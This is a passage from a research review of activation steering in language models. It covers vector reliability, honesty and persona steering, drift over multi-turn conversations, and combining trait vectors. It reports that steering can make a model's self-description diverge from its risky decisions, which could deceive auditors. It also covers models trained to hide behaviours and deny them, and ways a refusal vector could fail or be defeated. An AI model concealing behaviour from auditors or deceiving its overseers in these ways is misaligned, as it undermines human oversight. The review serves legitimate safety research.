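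Frising and Balcells's results may differ from Bas and Novak's partly because of how the vectors were made. *The Steerable Self* compared methods for steering Big Five traits in small Llama models. Adding a difference-of-means vector raised the judge's trait scores by about 25% at the best layer, and the method worked in both directions. Steering with a classifier's direction did not reliably change behaviour. Frising and Balcells's regression is closer to the classifier, since it is fitted to predict the score. They also added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, which is a weaker intervention than adding it throughout.

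### Inputs that move the opposite way

So far these figures are averages, and an average can hide a lot. Suppose a developer tests a refusal vector on ten harmful requests and gets these invented results:

| Requests | Chance of refusal without steering | Chance of refusal with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Six requests | 50% | 95% |
| Four requests | 90% | 70% |
| Average of all ten | 66% | 85% |

The average improves by 19 points, but the model now complies with four of the requests 30% of the time, up from 10%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one of those four to work.

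Real vectors do this too. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 sets of questions, each about one behaviour and each offering two answers. They measured how far the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, to the one that doesn't, $y^-$:

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues steered the model on each question at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of $m$. The line slopes upward if the vector works. They called a question anti-steerable if its line sloped downward, and almost half of the questions in several datasets were anti-steerable.

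Some of this variation came from the answer labels, not the behaviour. In one dataset, on whether a model accepts correction, steering worked better when the desired answer was labelled B. In another, on self-awareness, it worked better when the label was A. The researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples, but that didn't remove the effect. In other datasets the labels explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Mostly the same behaviours steered well in a Llama and a Qwen model, so the behaviour and the questions about it seem to matter more than the model.

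Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 36 of these behaviours on Llama 2 7B. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of all inputs, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. In his fuller account, Braun reports that the share was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six most steerable behaviours, depending on how he built the training prompts, and around half for the six least steerable. Making the desired answer less likely doesn't necessarily change the model's choice, but it could if a refusal was already borderline.

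### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs that a developer can check before steering anything. One is disagreement between the training pairs. With $d_i$ again standing for the difference within pair $i$, and $v$ for the average difference, the agreement is the mean cosine similarity

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\|d_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

Agreement among the pairs' difference vectors is close to 1 when they all point the same way. If their directions are scattered, the vectors mostly cancel, and their average resembles none of them. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher agreement, and it less often pushed them in the opposite direction to the one intended.

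The other sign is overlap between positive and negative examples along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measured the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each class:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

If the averages of the two classes are 2 units apart, $d'$ is 4 when each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 when the standard deviation is 2. Higher $d'$ values again went with more reliable steering.

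Braun's results suggest that making the training pairs agree better doesn't fix a poor vector. When he put an instruction for or against the behaviour in front of every training question, agreement rose sharply, and ten pairs were enough to give an almost stable vector for most behaviours, but steering was no more reliable. Presumably the pairs agreed because they shared an instruction, so their agreement is weak evidence that the behaviour itself has a consistent direction. Vectors made from different kinds of prompt could be almost at right angles to each other (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

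Braun concludes that some behaviours are hard to steer because the model represents them in a way that no single direction leads from "absent" to "present" from every starting activation. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which illustrates how a steering vector can have the reverse of its intended effect. If you start at Friday, on the other side of the circle, the step that leads from Monday to Tuesday points roughly backwards, towards Thursday. Braun doesn't show that his unsteerable behaviours have this shape, but an average over such steps would behave much like his worst vectors.

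Bas and Novak looked for a similar warning sign and didn't find one. Across their 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.045). This doesn't flatly contradict Braun and colleagues' results, because Bas and Novak did not divide the difference by the spread. They also correlated it with the final level of the trait rather than the change that steering caused, so a behaviour the model shows anyway would have scored well. But they used written answers, whereas Braun and colleagues' predictors come from two-choice questions put to one model. I would want to see the predictors work in free text before relying on them to approve a refusal vector.

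Good separation does not guarantee good steering either. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained linear predictors for five traits of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search. The predictors for eagerness to use tools and attitude to risk were almost equally accurate (an $R^2$ of 0.792 and 0.795). The tool-use vector made the agent use more tools, but the risk vector only suppressed the agent's existing behavior. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, in the outputs of attention heads, some vectors distinguish a concept well but consistently reduce its expression when added.

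Fan and colleagues check each answer as it begins. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, run the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compare the activations. A classifier then uses the differences to predict whether the full answer will be understeered, successful or oversteered. For difference-of-means vectors, it scored about 0.72 on concepts outside its training data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good enough to speed up the search for a coefficient, but the classifier would miss too many failures to serve as a safeguard.

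### When a model's self-description and decisions part

Judges and questionnaires mostly measure what a model says. Han and colleagues found that persona prompts change a model's self-description far more than its behavior, but this could be because a prompt works differently in a questionnaire than in a task. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation by adding the same vector at the same strength in both settings.

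The study covered four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. It measured decisions with two gambling games from psychology, one in which the player turns over cards and one in which the player pumps up a balloon. In both games, each further step can earn more or lose what the player has won. It measured self-description with a general Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire specifically about risky activities.

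The researchers made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The table compares the typical effect of each group with the effects of random vectors of the same strength. Effects are measured in standard deviations of those random effects, and the researchers disregarded any effect within 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Methods | Effect on decisions | Effect on self-description |
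|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | A command to take maximum risks; a stated intention to play for gain | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | The average difference between situations where it risked more and less; a classifier trained on such situations | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | Risky habits, such as speculative investing; thrill-seeking; a bold persona | 0.7 | 6.6 |
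| Big Five profiles | One description of a whole profile; five single-trait vectors combined | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of character changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed decisions in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Increasing the strength of these vectors to as much as eight times the usual level didn't help. Vectors made from the models' own choices had large effects on decisions in all 16 combinations, but little effect on what the models said about themselves.

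Only the vectors from game instructions affected both, and much of that effect came from a shortcut. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible also conveys a large number, and a vector for large numbers would raise the card count without changing the model's attitude to risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such shortcut directions from each vector, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on decisions, while those from the models' own choices kept 74%.

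The vectors that moved decisions were also nearly at right angles to those that moved self-description, so the researchers could combine one of each to push decisions and self-description in opposite directions. Depending on the model, between 69% and 89% of these combinations made the two diverge, so that a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk. An operator could use the same method to deceive an auditor. Self-ratings still respond to steering. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering moved models' numeric self-ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, which suggests that the ratings reflect something internal, though not necessarily what drives decisions.

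The study covers one trait and measures single decisions by the probabilities of the possible answers, with no reasoning beforehand. Steering other traits can change what a model does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B $100 and asked how much it would give to another player. With an altruism vector, the average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. The model gave a short justification with its decision, which may have helped the vector affect the choice.

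The same researchers' forgiveness vector badly misled the judge. After a betrayal in a trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent around $30, less than it sent without steering. The judge still rated this as more forgiving.

Yap's agents are further evidence that steering can change behavior, though a vector's label may be wrong. The unsteered agent mostly asked the user for help. The autonomy vector reduced its questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and increased its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five vectors, despite their different names, mainly shifted the same tendency to act rather than ask. Even the deference vector made the agent consult the user less.

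A disposition to take risks requires riskier decisions but not self-knowledge, since a reckless person may sincerely claim to be careful. Kocielnik and colleagues' description-based vectors changed how the models talked about themselves without making their decisions riskier, so they did not produce this trait. The vectors from the models' own choices came closer, but they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, which looks more like a strategy for one game than a trait.

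Whether a model that writes a refusal has actually refused depends on what else it can do. In a plain chat it has, because the user gets only text. An agent could decline in words and still run the harmful command, so a test of a refusal vector for agents has to record tool calls as well as text.

Questions about specific intentions may predict a model's behaviour better than questions about its character. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with a particular behaviour above about 0.20, while stated intentions reach about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested both kinds of question on eleven unsteered models. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.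 When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply, which suggests that the models had been following their earlier answers when those were still in the context.

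## Whether a steered trait carries over to new tasks and later turns

Kocielnik and colleagues used vectors that changed models' decisions in one gambling game but did little in another. An honesty vector has carried over much better. Herbster and colleagues built it from scenarios about admitting a mistake, then applied it unchanged to lies about facts, a game of deception and models with altered weights. They also tested steered models in conversations of five and ten turns. These experiments are the strongest evidence that steering can produce a durable trait, although the steering stayed on throughout.

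### Honesty beyond the training scenarios

The first check used 112 new scenarios of the same kind, with a system prompt telling the model to deflect. The target method raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 24 out of 100 to 77, and mirroring raised it to 62. The same two selective methods raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 31 to 66 and 54, respectively. Neither model scored as high as it did with an honest system prompt.

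The other tests covered different kinds of dishonesty. MASK, a standard benchmark, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, so a mistaken but sincere answer doesn't count as a lie. In the game Among Us, two impostors must deceive the other players, called crewmates, to win. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors. AuditBench is a set of models trained to hide a particular behaviour and deny it when asked. An investigator agent tries to uncover the behaviour, and in this test it could steer the model it was questioning.

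| Test on Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | Sent to target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Hidden behaviours found in AuditBench | 42–44% | Between 83% and 91% | Between 83% and 91% |

On MASK, the gains were largest for well-known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics. Qwen improved too, from 63.2% to 78.4% and 76.0% with the two selective methods. Plain fixed addition did about as well, with 77.1% on Llama and 78.8% on Qwen. The broad gains therefore seem to come from the vector itself, while the selective methods mainly reduce the side effects of steering.

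Among Us comes closest to a test of conduct, because steering changed who won the game. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty because, they say, their two methods cause no measurable loss of ability. But on Llama, the target method lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 82.2% to 65.8%, and an impostor that reasons worse will also lose more games. Mirroring lowered accuracy by only about three points, so its 80% crewmate win rate is better evidence of honesty than the target method's 95%. On Qwen, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points with the target method, and the crewmates still won far more often than without steering. Honesty probably explains most of the change, but the win rate doesn't show whether the impostor confessed or just went quiet.

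With AuditBench's own honesty-steering tool, the investigator found only 35–39% of the hidden behaviours, slightly fewer than with no steering, so a vector labelled "honesty" won't necessarily help uncover them. Herbster and colleagues credit their better result to both the selective methods and their new training scenarios. The scenarios plausibly helped, since they have a model admit something about itself, which is what the investigator wants it to do. This also makes AuditBench closer to the vector's training than Among Us is.

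### An old vector on a newly fine-tuned model

The AuditBench result is evidence that an old vector can still work after fine-tuning, because the vector came from the original Llama model and the hidden behaviours were in fine-tuned versions of it. Herbster and colleagues also tested the vector on a model whose whole character had changed. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it broadly misaligned, much as training on insecure code had done to other models. They then steered it with the old vector.

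| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | Sent to target | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

The old vector still worked for honesty, making the steered model more honest than the original, but the steered model still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. A model can be honest and still give bad advice, so we shouldn't expect an honesty vector to restore good character in general.

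Herbster and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't rotate the honesty direction, but their result doesn't rule out a partial rotation. If the direction had turned by 45 degrees, the old vector would still push about 71% as far along the new one (the cosine of 45 degrees), and a stronger coefficient could make up the difference. Extracting a new vector from the fine-tuned model and measuring its angle to the old one would show how far the direction had moved.

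AuditBench trained its models to resist questions, and the financial data had nothing to do with steering, so neither kind of fine-tuning was meant to defeat the vector. A much harder test would be to fine-tune the model with the vector switched on and reward it for lying anyway, as someone trying to defeat the vector could do. The finding is still useful for ordinary updates, because an operator could extract a vector from a version they trust and keep using it on later versions they trust less, instead of extracting a new one each time.

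### Five turns of honesty and ten of compassion

In the conversation tests, Herbster and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other. One played the assistant, with steering and a malicious system prompt, and the other played the user without steering.

In 20 of these conversations, the assistant was responsible for a failure with several parts and was instructed to admit as little as possible. In one, it had put a live access key into public code. Others drew on real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Over five turns, the user asked about one hidden part at a time and pressed harder when the assistant played it down. Another 40 conversations tested a compassion vector over ten turns, with an emotionally overwhelmed user looking for support and a system prompt telling the assistant to be dismissive.

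Honesty and compassion lasted to the end of the conversations with all three methods, on both Llama and Qwen. The methods differed in how much the model repeated itself. The researchers counted sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn, and four-token sequences that had already appeared. Both counts rise in long conversations even without steering. Fixed addition raised them most, and mirroring raised them least. In the honesty conversations, Llama steered by mirroring repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model prompted to be honest.

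In the compassion conversations, fixed addition on Llama raised the share of four-token sequences repeated within a single reply from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. The two selective methods kept the text coherent for all ten turns. In the honesty conversations, this repetition stayed below 5% with every method.

### Steering towards a topic for longer

Standard steering did much worse in a longer test. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five topics for 20 turns. The topics came from the steering benchmark AxBench and included islands, textures and negative art criticism. After the opening request, the user asked general follow-up questions that made sense only given the earlier replies. The researchers ran 30 conversations per method, and a judge model decided whether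 each reply was on topic and whether it was fluent.

The table compares the average of the first three turns with that of the last three.

| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

Standard steering kept pushing the model towards the topic as effectively as at the start, but the text fell into repetitive loops. With a system prompt, the model wrote fluently throughout but gradually dropped the topic.

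The third method, which Xenos and colleagues introduce, tries to remove everything from the vector except the intended concept. Suppose that most of the texts about islands in the training data also happen to be travel advice. A plain difference of means then points partly towards travel advice, and steering adds some of that to every token. To avoid this, the method compares the target concept with many others. It first finds the centre $\mu_G$, the average of all the concepts' mean activations, and computes a matrix $S_c$ that records how widely each concept's activations scatter around that centre in every direction. For a target concept $t$ and $N$ other concepts, it then forms

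$$A_t = S_t-\frac{r}{N}\sum_{c\neq t}S_c$$

where $r$ sets how heavily to penalise scatter that the other concepts show. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the directions along which the target scatters a lot and the others scatter little. Projecting the difference $\mu_t-\mu_G$ onto those directions gives the control vector.

In an invented example with two activations, the first tracks islands, the second tracks travel advice, and the difference is (3, 2). The target's scatter is 16 along the first and 11 along the second, while the average scatter for the other concepts is 2 and 20. With $r=1$ and no scatter shared between the two activations, the scores are 14 and −9. Keeping only the first direction changes the vector to (3, 0), which removes the travel advice component.

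Xenos and colleagues checked this on real activations by building training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of subjects. The skew cut the steering score of the unprojected vector by 46% and that of the projected vector by 12%.

The 80% in the 20-turn result may overstate how useful these conversations were, because after the first turn the judge did not score whether a reply answered the user's question. A fluent paragraph about islands counted as a success even if the user had wanted something else.

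Topics also faded in a ten-turn test in *DIAL* (2026), which uses a small trained network, called an adapter, instead of a fixed vector. The adapter takes an instruction and computes a new steering direction and threshold for every token, then moves the token only if it falls short of the threshold. Its training targets come from running the model with and without the instruction in the prompt and exaggerating the difference. At the strength used in this test, each token's target probability is proportional to p²/q, where p is its probability with the instruction and q is its probability without it.

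The test used Gemma-2-9B and 100 concepts that were absent from the adapter's training. Each conversation had ten requests. One comparison put the instruction only in the user's first message. Another used a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, and a label at the start of the model's first reply specified the concept. The judges scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
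|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, steering every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| LoRA, label in the first reply | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Without steering, the score at turn 10 was 0.16, so the prompt and the LoRA had lost almost all their effect by then. The adapter kept more of its effect than either of them but still lost more than half.

### Why the results differ

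Steered honesty lasted while steered topics faded, partly because the researchers set the steering strength differently. Herbster and colleagues set a minimum for coherence. Xenos and colleagues chose the strength based on first-turn performance, and at those settings only 65% of the standard method's early replies were fluent. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, and language models tend to continue patterns in that text, so a repetitive answer makes the next one more likely to be repetitive. Damage that is tolerable in a single answer can therefore build up and ruin a long conversation.

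Stored activations may make this worse. To save time, the software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, and each layer's attention reads them when the model produces a new token. Xenos and colleagues kept these results for all 20 turns. By the end, they were adding the control vector to the activations for each new token, and the model was also drawing on results from thousands of earlier tokens steered with the same vector.

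Adding a vector at every token can still work if the vector is good enough. Contrastive covariance steering does this with the same code as the standard method, with the strength tuned separately, and 83% of the late replies were still fluent. A purer vector limits the damage that builds up over a conversation by adding less unwanted material to each token, and selective steering limits it by changing fewer tokens. An operator could presumably combine the two.

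A model steered towards a topic such as islands has to mention it in every reply, and it soon runs out of new ways to do so. Honesty usually has no visible effect, since a truthful answer about the weather looks the same with or without the vector. Compassion lies between the two because a supportive reply has to express it, and there are few ways to say that something sounds painful. This is consistent with the greater repetition in the compassion conversations, though they were also twice as long. Refusal is like honesty in that it should show only when a request calls for it.

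Differences between the conversations help explain why the prompt's effect lasted much longer in the 20-turn test than in the ten-turn test. In the 20-turn test, the instruction was in the system prompt, and the follow-up questions referred back to replies that were already about the topic. In the ten-turn test, the instruction was in one early message and the requests came from a list of separate tasks, so each new request led the model away from the topic.

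The comparison with prompts also depends on how often the operator repeats the prompt. When *DIAL* put the instruction into every user message, the concept score at turn 10 was 1.27, well above the adapter's 0.69. Using the prompt and the adapter together gave 1.62. Much of steering's advantage over a prompt therefore comes from applying it repeatedly, which an operator can also do with a prompt.

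Training on longer conversations largely prevented the adapter's decline. The first version had learned only from single requests, so the researchers trained another with one to four unrelated earlier turns before half the examples. The new version's overall score, which combines concept, fluency and relevance to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the first version's ended at 0.75. Researchers usually extract control vectors from single answers too, so extracting them partway through conversations might help in the same way.

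### Characters drift without steering too

A steered trait has to persist in a model whose behaviour already shifts during a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, the longest study of this shift, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) prompted seven models to play eight fictional characters, such as Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews, and others were ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. To measure change without generating thousands of long dialogues, the researchers cut each one at ten points and added test questions at each cut.

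The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user wanted help with tasks. The models' personality scores and vocabulary moved towards those of the same model with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the character from the plain model had fallen by 41%. The dialogues all fitted within the models' context windows, so the drift wasn't caused by the instruction being cut off. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted.

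This drift had a safety benefit. At first, models playing a character answered more harmful requests than the plain models did. Across all the models, refusals of these requests later rose towards the plain model's level. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, initially answered a question about how to kill someone painfully but refused after 102 rounds. In the interview dialogues, the models also refused more harmless requests.

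These results suggest that a model tends to return to its trained behavior over a long conversation. If it was trained to refuse, its refusals may come back even after a prompt has weakened them. The same tendency works against an operator who uses a vector to make a model refuse when its training doesn't. It also complicates tests like the one with a malicious system prompt, since the prompt may lose its effect over time even without steering. Researchers therefore need to compare steered and unsteered models at the same turn, as Herbster and colleagues did.

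A model's default character isn't fixed either. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, both with copies of themselves and with other models. They turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the topic's average so that differences in style and behaviour stood out. Debates between copies of one model began in much the same place and ended in a region typical of that model, even when neither side had a position to defend. When two different models talked, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A vector tuned on a model that talks to people might therefore need a different strength when the same model works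 with other agents.

Ko and Geiping also summarise *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues. They found a direction in the activations along which models move away from their usual assistant character in long conversations, especially during meta-reflection or with vulnerable users. If drift has a consistent direction, an operator could in principle detect it by measuring how far each token lies along that direction, and correct it with selective steering. This would protect the model's default character, so its value depends on how good that character is.

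### When the vector is switched off

In all of these steering tests, the trait lasted because the software kept applying the vector. It applies the same push at turn 20 as at turn 1, so a long conversation mainly tests whether the push still works in a longer context and whether the text stays coherent. Keeping the vector on adds little or no delay. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token on Llama without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with it.

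Once the vector is removed, it has no effect on new conversations, because it never changed the model's weights. Within the same conversation, the text that the model wrote under steering remains in the context, and the model may continue in the same manner. If the software has also kept its cached results for that text, some of the steering continues, because new tokens draw on activations that the vector altered.

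The LoRA comparison in *DIAL* suggests that the words already in a conversation don't sustain a topic for long once the user asks about something else. After the first turn, the conversation contained a reply full of the concept but no new label, and the concept score fell from 1.62 to 0.46 at the next request. This isn't quite a removal test, since the extra weights stayed in place.

A steered manner or opinion may last longer than a steered topic. The debating models picked up habits from their partners' text alone. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found that unsteered models behaved more consistently with what they had said about sycophancy when those answers were still in the conversation. A model that has been honest for five turns under steering might therefore stay honest for a while after steering stops, if only because its earlier answers are still in the conversation.

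To test directly whether a steered trait persists, researchers could steer a model for five turns, remove the vector, and continue for five more. They would do this once with the cached activations kept and once with them recomputed from the same text without steering. Comparing the two runs would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the altered activations. For a refusal vector, they would also need to repeat the harmful request in a new conversation. A model that keeps refusing after the vector is removed may only be repeating a refusal still in its context, which a user can clear by starting again.

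## Combining traits and avoiding side effects

One vector is not enough to give a model a safe character. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, for example, didn't stop a misaligned model from giving bad advice. A developer who wants a model to be honest, considerate and willing to refuse would need at least three vectors at once, and Calcagni lists twelve traits.

### What has to hold for two vectors to add up

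When the software adds two vectors at the same layer, the activations become

$$h' = h+\alpha_1 v_1+\alpha_2 v_2$$

Suppose both vectors have length 1, their coefficients are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and the angle between them is $\theta$. Together they move the activations $\alpha_1+\alpha_2\cos\theta$ along the first vector. If they are perpendicular, the cosine is 0 and the second has no effect along the first. If the cosine is 0.75, a coefficient of 1 on the second vector also moves the activations 0.75 along the first. The directions therefore have to be nearly perpendicular, or the developer has to adjust the coefficients for the overlap.

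Perpendicular vectors can also interact in later layers, so adding the vectors doesn't always add their effects. Suppose part of a later layer computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1.5)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sizes of the pushes along two perpendicular vectors. If either push is 1 and the other is 0, the result is 0. If both are 1, the result is 0.5, so the two vectors together have an effect that neither has alone. Neural networks contain many thresholds of roughly this kind, so only experiments can show whether the effects of two vectors add up.

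Adding more vectors does more damage to the model, even if their effects combine perfectly. The sum of $n$ perpendicular vectors, each of length 1 with coefficient $\alpha$, has length $\alpha\sqrt{n}$. If the damage grows with the square of that length, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for one vector with a small coefficient, $n$ vectors do about $n$ times the damage of one. To use four vectors with no more damage than one, a developer would have to halve each coefficient. This is only a rough estimate, and overlapping vectors would do more damage.

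### Adding and subtracting personality vectors

*PERSONA*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has the most favourable results. It tests ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait (such as "outgoing" and "solitary"), using a judge model to score the steered answers from 0 to 100.

The researchers first varied the coefficient of single vectors between −1 and 2. For most traits, the score rose almost linearly, but by very different amounts. A coefficient of 2 raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2 but self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. The researchers attribute the small rise in self-interest to safety training. Dependability started at 93.5 and had almost no room to rise. Combining vectors with equal coefficients therefore doesn't produce an evenly balanced character.

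Next, they added two vectors, each with a coefficient of 1, and also scored a third trait that they were not trying to change.

| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Both intended traits were almost as strong together as they were alone. The nervous vector also made the model more careless, as expected given that the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.601. This side effect was additive too. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 and the nervous vector alone raised it by 7.7. Adding both increases to the baseline predicts a score of 11.2, which is the score the judge gave.

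In another test, the researchers kept the outgoing vector at 1 and moved the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing vector gave a model that was extraverted but less agreeable.

These results cover favourable cases. The researchers describe their vectors as approximately perpendicular, but the cosine similarity is 0.751 for calm and dependable, 0.635 for outgoing and careless, and −0.714 for calm and careless. For the addition test they picked inventive and nervous, which hardly overlap. *PERSONA*'s best-known result comes from steering one trait at a time, so it isn't evidence about combinations. It averaged 9.60 out of 10 on a personality benchmark, against 9.61 for fine-tuning and 9.43 for the best prompting method.

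*PERSONA* also includes a system that can combine up to five vectors. Before each reply, the model predicts a coefficient for each Big Five trait based on the situation, and the software adds the vectors whose coefficients are large enough. This adds 0.62 seconds per reply. Over 800 turns of role-play, a judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones 73–91% of the time, depending on the model, but only 48–61% of the time on depth and relevance of information. Because the comparison was with unsteered replies, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from combining vectors rather than from steering at all.

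### Training each vector around the others

Vectors can also interfere when the software adds them at different layers. The first vector changes the activations that reach the second one's layer, and a developer who made the second vector from an unsteered model never saw activations like those. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, a paper at the ICML conference, deal with this by making the vectors in order:

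1. Train a classifier for the first trait on ordinary activations, and use its weights as the first vector.
2. Run the model with that vector switched on at randomly chosen strengths.
3. Train the second trait's classifier on a mixture of these activations and ordinary ones.
4. Repeat for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors switched on.

The random strengths are unrelated to the second trait, so its classifier performs best when it doesn't use the first vector's direction. When Hoppe and colleagues trained the vectors separately, some of them overlapped heavily, including those for extraversion and openness. Training them in sequence removed most of the overlap.

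They then tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. The table also gives perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
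| Trained in order | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors nearly tripled perplexity and barely moved the traits. Training the vectors in order worked much better, but it depended on choosing good layers. With randomly chosen layers, perplexity was about the same (14.79), but extraversion and neuroticism scores were even lower than with the separately trained vectors.

The three vectors together still raised perplexity by 46%. Hoppe and colleagues had allowed a single vector to raise it by up to 50% when they set its maximum strength. They expect the safe strength of each vector to fall as more traits are active, which agrees with the rough estimate above. Training the vectors in order might also change what a vector means. If calm and dependable behaviour go together in a model, a dependability vector with all the calm removed may no longer capture dependability.

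GPT-4's scores were based on short sentences the model wrote about itself in response to items such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", which are weak evidence of how the model behaves. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined five single-trait vectors, the models' decisions about risk didn't change.

### Up to four writing styles at once

Writing styles have proved much harder to combine. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they chose the layer and coefficient that gave the strongest effect while keeping coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then compared four ways of combining vectors:

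- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector whatever part of it lies along the first, then add both at full strength.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer, at full strength.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own coefficient and add the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale every vector to length 1, average them, and multiply by one shared coefficient.

The table shows the results with two vectors. "Trait change" is the difference between each preference's score and the score it reached alone, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

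| Method | Trait change, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Trait change, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the preferences, and only the unit norm method kept the text coherent in both models. Often one preference also dominated the other. Removing the overlap between vectors didn't prevent any of this, so overlap can't be the whole problem. (The comparison between methods is less clean than it looks, because the first three are identical whenever the two vectors belong at different layers.)

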